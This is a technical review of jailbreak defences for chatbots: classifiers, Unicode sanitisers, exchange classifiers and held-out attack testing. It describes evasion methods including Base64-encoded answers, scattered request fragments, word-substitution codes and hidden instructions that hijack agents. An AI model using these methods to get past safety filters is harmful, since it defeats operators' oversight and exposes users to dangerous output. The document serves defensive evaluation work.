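On Meta's private benchmark of English prompts, the larger of the two models caught 97.5% of jailbreaks while flagging 1% of harmless prompts. The first version caught 21.2% at the same false-positive rate. The smaller model, with 22 million parameters, caught 88.7% and took about a fifth of the time, but it was clearly weaker in other languages. Meta tested on datasets that were not in the training data, which makes the test more informative, but outsiders can't repeat it.

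Li and colleagues measured far lower detection rates for Prompt Guard 2, which caught 11.9% of the risky queries in their main benchmark and 24.9% in the one adapted from public datasets. Many of those queries, such as plain requests for malicious code, don't try to override any instructions, so Prompt Guard 2 was never meant to flag them. The reported figures combine all risks, so it is unclear how many real jailbreaks the classifier missed. An operator using it still needs another check for harmful content.

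The model can process only 512 tokens at a time, and Meta advises splitting longer prompts and checking the parts in parallel. The average DAN prompt in Shen and colleagues' collection just fits within this limit, but unusual characters may push it over by increasing the number of tokens. If the operator's software cuts off the excess before the check, part of the prompt reaches the chatbot unchecked.

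### Teaching a classifier that odd text can be harmless

A classifier trained on disguised attacks and ordinary harmless messages may learn that every disguise is an attack. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by dividing risky queries into 160 kinds and pairing each kind with a harmless counterpart of the same form. For example, they paired a request to decode and carry out an encoded instruction with a request to decode the word "Hello". They paired a URL-encoded attack with a question about why URLs contain "%20" for a space, and a word with stray letters and digits in it with a question about order number A7B3D.

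Role-play jailbreaks also have harmless counterparts. The counterpart of a DAN prompt asks the chatbot to be a creative writing assistant and help with a science-fiction story. The counterpart of a fake developer mode prompt asks how to open the real developer mode to debug a web page.

The team used 74 open models to write such pairs, other models to check the labels, and a translation model to extend the set to 133 languages. This produced 935,405 training queries, slightly more than half of them harmless. The method suits Unicode disguises well, because a classifier trained on both a flag emoji and a hidden sentence could learn that tag characters can encode either one. But none of the published examples of obfuscation contains look-alike or invisible characters. The one labelled "Unicode" spells out code points in ordinary letters and digits. An operator would have to add pairs with unusual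 characters, such as Persian text that correctly uses an invisible character and an English word split by the same character.

The F1 scores also don't show how many false alarms there were. The published precision (the share of flags that were correct) and recall (the share of risky queries found) imply that the largest model, in its fast mode, flagged about 5% of the harmless queries in the main benchmark and 37% in the one adapted from public datasets. Those harmless queries are unusually hard to classify because the first set imitates attacks and the second comes from attack datasets. The rate on ordinary messages should be lower, but it would need to be much lower for automatic blocking.

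A classifier's F1 score can improve while its false-positive rate gets worse. When Li and colleagues attached heads to Llama Guard 3, an older classifier from Meta, its F1 score on the main benchmark rose from 67.7% to 85.2%, and it found 94.1% of the risky queries instead of 52.5%. But the same scores imply that the share of harmless queries it flagged rose from about 2% to 23%. A higher threshold might have given a better trade-off, but the team used a fixed one of 0.5. They also acknowledge that they built the taxonomy, the training data and two of the three benchmarks themselves, which may favor their own models.

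### Giving a model a list of jailbreak techniques

A large model can use a jailbreak taxonomy without being trained on it if the operator puts the taxonomy in the model's instructions. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) tested this with GPT-5. Its taxonomy sorts jailbreaks into seven families by how they work rather than by the harm they cause. The families include impersonation, persuasion, obfuscation and conflicting goals, and a DAN prompt can belong to more than one.

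The test material came from 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome, who each had two hours to attack Minerva, an Italian model with 7 billion parameters. They produced 1,364 dialogues, mostly in Italian, and 185 of the attacks succeeded. For the detection test, the researchers kept 91 successful attacks and left out those aimed at the system's hidden instructions, where the user's intent was harder to judge. GPT-5 received the user's messages and had to name a jailbreak technique or answer "benign".

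GPT-5 detected 65.9% of the attacks without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. The taxonomy added 13 detections and lost two. If it made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the test contained no harmless conversations, so a judge that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. A list of techniques could easily make a model more suspicious in general, and we can't tell from these results whether that happened or the model's judgement improved.

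The taxonomy also did little to help GPT-5 name the right technique. When the researchers asked which techniques a dialogue contained, GPT-5 found on average 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26% with it. This matters less for blocking prompts than for logging them, since an operator might want to know whether obfuscation or role-play is becoming more common.

### Checking raw text, normalised text or both

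A classifier that receives only the normalised text can miss that the text was disguised, and it is affected by any mistake the sanitiser makes. One that receives only the raw text may not recognise a disguised word. Running the classifier on both versions and blocking if either result is unsafe protects against both failures, but a false alarm on either version is then enough to block harmless text.

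Suppose a classifier flags 1% of harmless messages in both their original and normalised versions. Blocking a message when either version is flagged would then block between 1% of harmless messages, if the false alarms fall on the same messages, and 2%, if they never do. For English, the rate should be close to 1%, because normalisation leaves most messages unchanged and the classifier gives both versions the same result. If normalisation changed 3% of harmless messages, and the classifier newly flagged a tenth of those, the total would rise from 1% to 1.3%. The second check also adds little computation, since the operator needs to run it only when the two versions differ.

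The trade-off is less favourable for a service with many Russian or Greek users, unless the operator maps only words that mix alphabets. Mapping look-alike letters in ordinary Russian or Greek words produces fragments that resemble obfuscation, so the classifier may flag them.

The filter should block a message when both results are unsafe and send it to a slower judge when they differ. Allowing messages with differing results would cause fewer false alarms than blocking them, but an attacker would then need to get only one version past the classifier. The judge can receive both versions and a list of the characters that the sanitiser changed, so it has both the meaning and the evidence of disguise.

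### Why checking the answer helps

A chatbot that understands a disguised request normally replies in ordinary spelling. If a user uses look-alike letters to ask about pianos, the answer will still contain the plain word "piano". An output guard can therefore catch a harmful answer even if an unanticipated disguise got the request past the sanitiser and the input guard.

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a filtering service for companies that build on Amazon's cloud, applies this principle in the first of its three layers. AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends letting encoded text through to the chatbot and checking the answer, rather than trying to decode every prompt. An attacker can put one encoding inside another or hide an encoded passage in normal text, and a filter that tried to undo every combination would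 use a lot of computation and flag harmless product codes and program code.

This argument makes sense for encodings such as Base64, which people can combine without limit, but it isn't a good reason to skip Unicode normalisation, which is a short, fixed procedure.

A user can get around the first layer by asking for an encoded answer. In AWS's example, a company has blocked discussion of Amazon's stock. The user writes "amazon" in Base64 and asks the chatbot to reply with the stock symbol in Base64 too, so neither the blocked topic nor the answer appears in readable form.

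The second layer, a filter for prompt attacks, is meant to block requests for encoded answers. In the optional third layer, the customer describes encoded text as a forbidden topic, and the service blocks it in both prompts and answers. That may suit a bank's support chatbot, but it would be a nuisance in a programming assistant, where people ask about Base64 for ordinary reasons. AWS recommends testing with legitimate text that resembles an encoding. Its post describes its own product and gives no detection or false-positive rates, so it isn't evidence of how well the layers work.

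An answer check can also come too late for agents, which are AI systems that can run programs or change files. If an agent deletes a file before it writes its answer, blocking the answer doesn't restore the file. Li and colleagues put the prompt check first because their guardrail protects agents. An agent's operator has to check each proposed action before the agent carries it out.

### Constitutional classifiers

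Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published the most extensive tests of prompt and answer checks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the system should allow and forbid. For chemical weapons, it allows explaining high-school chemistry but forbids obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example prompts and answers for each category. The researchers then varied these examples using translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, and trained one classifier for prompts and another for answers.

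The answer classifier scores the reply after every token and stops it when the score exceeds a threshold, so the user can read the answer as the chatbot writes it. The prompt classifier was also trained to block attempts to agree on a code with the chatbot, since such a code could get a reply past the answer classifier.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody obtained answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. The team then trained a version that needed less computation. Compared with an unprotected model, it raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The team tested this version only with automated attacks, of which it blocked over 95%,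 so these tests did not show that either version had both a low refusal rate and resistance to human attackers. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty on the first generation had produced one universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further attacks revealed. Attackers got past the prompt classifier by scattering pieces of a request through a harmless-looking text and having the chatbot reassemble them. They also had the chatbot replace sensitive words with innocent ones. If a user tells a chatbot to call pianos "bicycles" and then asks how to tune a bicycle, the answer looks odd but doesn't mention pianos. An answer classifier that doesn't receive the prompt can't decode it.

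Anthropic's solution is an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. The team then reduced its cost in two steps. They first added a small classifier that screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. Then they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the chatbot computes anyway:

probability of harm = σ(w · h + b)

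Here h is the list of the chatbot's internal numbers at the current token, w and b are weights learned in training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so a single odd token doesn't stop an answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate small model needs 8 billion.

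To test each system, the team asked attackers for a single method that would work on eight forbidden questions. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
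| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and convincing, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious jailbreaks, so finding only one could be partly luck. The bounty rules, the questions and the protected chatbot also changed between tests. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

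How much the refusal rate improved depends on which older system is used for comparison. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and their two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. All of these rates are low enough for automatic blocking on most services.

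The final system also shows how a weak alarm can be useful. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. More than 99% of the probe's alarms therefore led to a second check without a refusal.

Most operators can't copy the whole system, because a probe needs the chatbot's internal activations, which a business that rents a chatbot normally can't access. These classifiers also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their constitution doesn't cover a DAN-style prompt that asks for something else. An operator can still use an exchange classifier with a different list of rules, because the classifier needs only the text of the prompt and the answer.

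Coded answers can also be less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very difficult science questions, first normally and then inside two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filter this way may therefore receive a wrong answer. But the loss varied a lot between the two attacks, and a better disguise might preserve more of the chatbot's ability.

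### What safety training adds

The chatbot's refusal training is the only check that always applies to exactly the tokens the chatbot acts on, so a sanitiser can't cause a mismatch between the text checked and the text acted on. A model that has decoded a disguised request can refuse it like any other. But the persona in a DAN-style prompt targets that same model, so the operator can't rely on refusal training alone.

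In Sharma and colleagues' automated test, the chatbot refused 14% of the held-out jailbreak attempts without the classifiers, compared with over 95% when they were on. The test concerned chemical weapons and combined many techniques, so the 14% doesn't measure how often the chatbot refuses prompts with altered spelling.

The Italian dialogues give a rough success rate for disguised prompts, though on Minerva, a much weaker model. Encoding and obfuscation succeeded in 13 of 139 conversations (9.4%), the lowest rate among Giarrusso and colleagues' seven families of techniques. Plain requests with no technique succeeded in 7 of 110 (6.4%), and DAN prompts in 7 of 22 (31.8%). On Minerva, at least, role-play was a bigger danger than disguise. The obfuscation family includes misspellings, paraphrases and other languages as well as Unicode look-alikes, and these attacks may have failed because such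 a small model couldn't interpret the altered text.

Safety training and a guardrail classifier protect better together if they fail on different prompts. Anthropic's tests support this indirectly. The probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and pairing the probe with a classifier let fewer attacks through than pairing two separate classifiers. If a chatbot and its guardrail both recognise harmful requests only in ordinary spelling, the same disguise can defeat both. Including disguised requests in the chatbot's safety training can reduce that risk, but the training also needs harmless requests in the same disguises so that the chatbot doesn't learn to refuse unusual characters in general.

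## Testing whether the defence works

The operator has to send prompts through the complete system and record what each part does, because separate tests of a filter and a chatbot don't show whether the same obfuscation defeats both. The operator should separately report filter misses, harmful completions, false positives in each language, and delay.

### What to count

Suppose an operator tests a system with 1,000 obfuscated prompts. The filter misses 400 of them, and the chatbot complies with 20 of those 400. The miss rate is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%, and the harmful-completion rate is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The rates differ because the chatbot refuses or misunderstands the other 380 prompts that get past the filter.

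Running the same prompts without the filter shows how much the filter contributed. If the chatbot alone complies with 25 of them, the filter blocked 600 prompts but prevented only five harmful completions. The miss rate still matters because it caps the harmful-completion rate for any other chatbot used with the filter. If the operator switches to a model that understands and obeys all 400 missed prompts, that rate rises from 2% to 40% with no change in the filter.

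| Quantity | Decision it informs |
|---|---|
| Filter misses | Whether to change the sanitiser, the word list or the classifier |
| Harmful completions | Whether to launch the service, and whether it needs an output guard |
| False positives in each language | Where to set the threshold, and whether to block flagged messages or check them again |
| Delay | Which checks to run on every message |

The 2025 test of six guardrails measured only the first of these. If the system has an output guard, the operator should also record how many harmful completions the guard blocked.

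The operator should report the delay for flagged messages separately, because an average over all messages can hide most of it. If a slow judge takes five seconds and receives 0.2% of messages, it adds only 10 milliseconds to the average, but the users whose messages it checks wait five seconds. The operator should also time altered messages, since unusual characters increase the number of tokens a classifier has to process.

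If 20 of 1,000 independent prompts produce harmful completions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3% to 3.1%, so 25 in the next test wouldn't show that the defence had got worse. Testing 1,000 prompts made by altering 50 originals provides less information than testing 1,000 independent prompts, because variants of the same original tend to succeed or fail together.

### Deciding whether an answer is harmful

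A model can fail to refuse a jailbreak prompt and still produce nothing harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models and graded the answers in several ways. One method searched for typical refusal phrases and counted an attack as successful if it found none. By this measure, attacks that translated the request into a rarely used language succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%). When a language model graded the content of the answers, the figure was 4 of 150 (2.7%).

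The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A chatbot that receives a prompt full of look-alike letters could similarly just correct the spelling or explain the characters. A search for refusal phrases would count either kind of answer as a successful jailbreak.

The language model followed a published scoring method that rates how specific and how convincing an answer is, each from 1 to 5:

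score = (specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8

A refusal scores 0, and Nguyen and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a success. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625, so it counts. This measure is closer to what an operator wants to know, but the researchers hadn't checked their grader against independent human labels. An operator who uses a similar grader should have people label a sample of answers, including some in other languages, and check where their labels differ from the grader's scores.

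### Errors in each language

Overall rates mostly reflect the language with the most users. If 95% of a service's harmless messages are in English and 5% are in Persian, and the filter flags 0.1% of the English messages and 10% of the Persian ones, the overall false-positive rate is only about 0.6%.

A low false-positive rate in one language can also mean that the filter barely recognises anything in that language. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five hate-speech filters in eleven languages. A keyword list flagged 52.7% of the harmless English examples, which were chosen to resemble hateful ones, and only 4.3% of the harmless Arabic ones, but it also missed every Arabic example of implicit hate. *SingGuard* (2026), a report on a guardrail for text and images, describes the same pattern in several guardrail classifiers, which were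 seldom wrong when they flagged a non-English prompt but missed many unsafe prompts.

A classifier can also flag harmless text by mistake. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a company's report on its own classifier, an early version did this with non-Latin scripts because the developers had translated only the harmful training examples. The operator therefore needs both the miss rate and the false-positive rate for every language the service supports.

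### The test procedure

A test can proceed from the simplest material to the least familiar:

1. Plain jailbreak prompts.
2. The same prompts with altered characters.
3. Harmless texts altered in the same ways.
4. Ordinary messages in all the service's languages.
5. Held-out families of attacks.

The plain prompts are the baseline. If the filter misses a prompt in ordinary spelling, better normalisation won't help. If the chatbot refuses nearly all the plain prompts, as GPT-4o did with the old DAN prompt, the harmful-completion rate will probably be low whatever the filter does.

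The baseline also exposes bad test questions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that some prompts labelled "harmful" in published collections, such as a request to explain how adult websites charge for subscriptions, are harmless to answer. A chatbot will answer such a question without a jailbreak, and the answer shouldn't count as a success for the attacker.

Altering the same prompts, rather than collecting new ones, lets the operator compare each prompt with its plain version. The operator should make one kind of change at a time before combining them, so that a miss can be traced to a particular step of the sanitiser. The operator can also check the sanitiser's output against the original text. In their study of AI-text detectors, Shill and Nandi found that cleaning restored 97% of texts with inserted zero-width characters to their exact original bytes.

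Testing with harmless altered text shows whether the filter recognises attacks or only unusual characters. If it flags 95% of both, it can't tell disguised jailbreaks from disguised recipes. The same test shows whether the chatbot can read the altered text. If it can't answer a disguised question about how many keys a piano has, a low harmful-completion rate may only mean that it couldn't read the jailbreak prompts.

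Running the filter on ordinary, unaltered messages from past traffic measures the false-positive rate that users will experience. Each language needs its own sample, and a small sample leaves the rate uncertain. Even if the filter flags none of 300 harmless Thai messages, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

### Holding out whole families

A held-out family is a kind of attack that the builders of a defence never see and the operator uses only for testing. Setting aside a random tenth of the known attacks isn't enough, because that tenth resembles the rest too closely.

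Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets to compare a classifier's performance on datasets it had been trained on with its performance on datasets it hadn't. On new prompts from the training datasets, the classifier had an AUC of 0.997. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Fomin left each dataset in turn out of the training and tested the classifier on it, the AUC fell to 0.912.

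One likely reason is that classifiers learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Most of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, and another classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. A jailbreak classifier could fail in the same way if all its Unicode examples came from one program that alters text in a characteristic way.

Published detection rates can also differ greatly from results on other data. Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5% of jailbreaks in Fomin's collection, with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Meta reported much higher detection rates on its own benchmark, with a false-positive rate of 1%. On Fomin's data, another detector flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts but missed every plain harmful request, and a third caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

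*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guardrail models. The one with the best overall accuracy correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of newly written ones. Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in its training data. The drop is too large to be chance, even with only 145 new prompts. But many of the new prompts were disguised as business or research requests, which may have made them harder to classify, so the test can't show whether novelty or difficulty caused the drop.

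Evaluations should report results for each held-out attack family separately, because a pooled rate can hide a complete failure on one of them. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports on a classifier with a pooled detection rate of 73%. It caught all 60 attacks with machine-optimised gibberish and all 100 encoded in Base64, but none of the 60 that split a request into parts. The system decoded Base64 before classifying the text, which makes that result less impressive.

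With a much lower threshold, Reflex-Guard also caught all of the split requests and flagged none of 2,000 harmless prompts. But once the builders adjust a defence to a family of attacks, that family is no longer held out, so a fair test of the new threshold would need a different family. The easiest way to keep test attacks hidden from the builders is to have someone outside the team write them.

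### The Intel study

In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) separated the families more strictly. The two Intel researchers attacked Laya, an open model that takes a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and assigns each answer a probability. For example, it can label a customer's message as positive, negative or neutral, but it doesn't generate text.

The test used 566 synthetic items, which a language model had written and labelled, and 81 ways of altering them. Some alterations added an instruction telling Laya which label to choose, or a claim that a reviewer had already confirmed one. Others changed the characters or padded the text with irrelevant sentences. An added instruction or claim counted as successful if it changed a correct answer to the label the attacker wanted, while a character change only had to cause a wrong answer.

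Khan and P divided the attacks into four build families and nine held-out families. They wrote a sanitiser using only the build families and froze it before producing any held-out results. To prove this, they recorded a hash of its code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits it. The sanitiser removes zero-width spaces, replaces Cyrillic look-alikes inside Latin words, and deletes sentences that match a list of suspicious phrases.

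They also wrote a broader sanitiser that applies NFKC, removes all format characters and variation selectors, and replaces Greek look-alikes too. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on a fine-tuned version of Laya.

| Attacks | No sanitiser | Frozen sanitiser | Broader sanitiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build families: added sentences | 22.9% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Build families: character noise and padding | 17.5% | 12.0% | 15.7% |
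| Held-out sentences | 36.8% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Held-out Unicode changes | 34.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% |

The frozen sanitiser cut the sentence attacks it was built from by 72%, but held-out sentence attacks by only 27%. For the other two build families, character noise and padding, the cut was about a third. The character noise included typos and capital letters, which the sanitiser had no rules for.

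The frozen sanitiser also cut the success rate of held-out Unicode changes by about a third. The broader one cut it to 1.5%, but Khan and P wrote that sanitiser with the list of attack families in mind, so they don't count this as a held-out result. The result is still encouraging because the sanitiser's character rules are much like ordinary normalisation. Neither sanitiser changed the model's overall accuracy on unaltered items. However, the broader one raised the success rate of held-out padding attacks from 21.6% to 26.6%, so it's worth retesting every attack family after a change, including those the change wasn't meant to affect.

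The researchers also fine-tuned Laya on attacked copies of its training examples, using only the build families, and compared it with a model given the same number of extra examples without attacks. Held-out sentence attacks fell from 33% to 3%, but character edits fell only from 25% to 20%. The character-edit figures average held-out Unicode changes with padding. Unicode changes alone fell by only about three percentage points, from roughly 35%, and training on character noise alone reduced them by 3.7 points. In this study, normalisation was therefore far more effective than training against unusual characters.

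Khan and P also tested checks that estimate whether an answer is trustworthy without knowing the correct one. One check deletes the names of the possible answers from the text and measures how much the probabilities change. It detected successful held-out sentence attacks with an AUC of 0.95, but its AUC on Unicode changes and padding was 0.46, no better than chance. The model's low confidence was a better sign of those attacks, with an AUC of 0.84.

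The thresholds for these checks were less reliable on new data. Khan and P set them so that the checks would flag 5% of unaltered items in familiar test sets. On a new set of labels and on text in other languages, the checks flagged 8% to 18%. At those rates, 10,000 harmless messages would produce 800 to 1,800 false alarms instead of the expected 500. An operator who adds a language should measure the false-positive rate again before keeping the old threshold.

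### Attackers who try more than once

An average success rate measures how often an attacker succeeds with one attempt using a randomly chosen string. Suppose an attacker has ten strings and ten prompts, and each string works on only one prompt, with no two working on the same one. The average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who tries all ten strings on each prompt succeeds on every prompt.

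Khan and P calculated what an attacker could achieve with 34 held-out strings. With the frozen sanitiser in place, each string succeeded on an average of 18% of items, but at least one of the 34 strings worked for 84% of items.

| Strings tried on each item | No sanitiser | Frozen sanitiser | Fine-tuned on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 5% |
| 5 | 54% | 49% | 15% |
| 10 | 65% | 60% | 26% |
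| 34 | 87% | 84% | 58% |

The sanitiser lowers the success rate by about a fifth when an attacker tries one string, but hardly at all when the attacker tries all 34. Fine-tuning on attacks works better, though the success rate still rises from 5% with one string to 58% with all 34. The 34 strings don't include attacks that only change characters, so the table doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by trying one Unicode change after another.

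If the attempts were independent and each had the same chance of success, p, a formula would give the chance of at least one success in K attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. With an 18% chance per attempt and 34 attempts, the same formula gives 99.9%, well above the 84% that Khan and P measured. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but they aren't, because some items resist nearly every string. Operators should therefore measure the success rate over repeated attempts rather than calculate it from a single-attempt average.

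Repeating the same prompt can work too, because a chatbot's output is partly random. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. With one attempt each, none succeeded. After 100 attempts each, their model-based grader found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, while one of the researchers, who read the answers informally, estimated about 42%. Plain prompts therefore need as many attempts as altered ones in a test, so that the effect of repetition isn't mistaken for the effect of the disguise.

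The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar effect with AI agents in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Instructions hidden in an agent's data succeeded 57% of the time on average across five tasks, and the average rose to 80% when the team tried each attack 25 times. Because the average combines tasks as different as sending a harmless email and running a malicious program, CAISI recommends reporting each task separately.

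Reporting only an attack's most successful setting can understate how many prompts get through, because other settings may work on different prompts. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that all tested settings together succeeded on 18 to 33 percentage points more prompts than the best single setting. A useful report gives the share of prompts that succeed at least once within one, five, ten and more attempts. Operators can also use these figures to decide how many flagged messages to allow before suspending an account.

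### How far the Intel results carry over

Laya resembles a guardrail classifier more than a chatbot, since it reads a text once and assigns a label. The study is therefore somewhat relevant to filters, but it includes no DAN-style prompts and does not measure harmful completions. Laya also cannot ignore an added sentence, refuse, or ask what the user means, as a model that writes text could.

All the data are synthetic, and a language model labelled them. Every version tested comes from one model family, and the researchers trained each attack-resistant version only once. Most of the held-out attack families contain at most a handful of strings or edits. The researchers wrote these attacks as well as the defences, so someone else's attacks could produce quite different percentages.

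Khan and P's comparisons are more credible because they wrote down 16 predictions, all but one before they ran any experiments, and reported that five held, five held in part and six failed. Fomin and Young also found a gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks in actual guardrail classifiers. An operator can reasonably expect such a gap but shouldn't expect it to be 72% against 27%.

### What to log

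For each message, the log should contain the raw text, the code points the sanitiser changed, the filter's scores before and after sanitising, the final decision, the language and the delay. It should also record the versions of the sanitiser, look-alike table, classifier and chatbot, because a score can't be interpreted later without them. The raw text may contain personal information, so the operator should restrict access to it and delete it after a fixed period.

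A test needs a record of every attempt, not just the totals. Khan and P stored the result for each item, so they could recompute all their figures. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend recording the grader's version and instructions, the number of attempts, and the rule for stopping. Readers can't compare two success rates without knowing the number of attempts behind each.

### When to test again

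A new chatbot model needs to be tested with attacks designed for it, because old attacks can make it look much safer than it is. CAISI's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the team created attacks specifically for that model, the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks that hadn't been used to develop the attack.

A new tokeniser may split the same characters differently, which could change which alterations the filter misses and which the chatbot can still read. In the Intel study, the loss of correct answers closely followed the increase in the number of tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Any threshold for characters per token also has to be reset for the new tokeniser.

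A new Unicode version adds characters that an older sanitiser may not recognise. *Stringalign* (2026), a paper on software for comparing texts, notes that Unicode provides its lists of look-alike characters as data files. A software update can replace such a file and change the sanitiser's output without anyone editing its code. After an update, or a change to any program that handles messages before the filter does, the operator should rerun the altered prompts and the ordinary messages, then read the ones whose result changed.

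### Signs that a defence is failing

The input guard may be missing obfuscated prompts if the output guard is blocking more harmful answers to prompts that the input guard approved, or if an account keeps sending variants of a flagged message after the flags have stopped. More complaints from speakers of one language suggest that an update has raised the false-positive rate for that language.

An operator can also watch for changes in the pattern of a classifier's scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested this on 20 simulated changes in the incoming messages and detected 17. But one classifier gave attacked prompts scores of about 0.01, the same as for safe text. Monitoring scores can't reveal an attack that the classifier confidently labels safe, so sudden drops in alarms need explaining as well as rises.

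A guardrail that writes its verdict can also fail by answering the harmful request instead of classifying it, which Young found two of the ten models sometimes did. Software that looks only for the word "unsafe" in the reply would let the request through. It should treat any reply that isn't a valid verdict as an error and hold the request for another check.

Known test messages can reveal a broken filter before users do. The shop with the refund filter could send its altered "Refund" through the system every hour and raise an alarm if the message doesn't reach staff. It could also check that the filter doesn't flag a correctly written Persian message containing a zero-width non-joiner.
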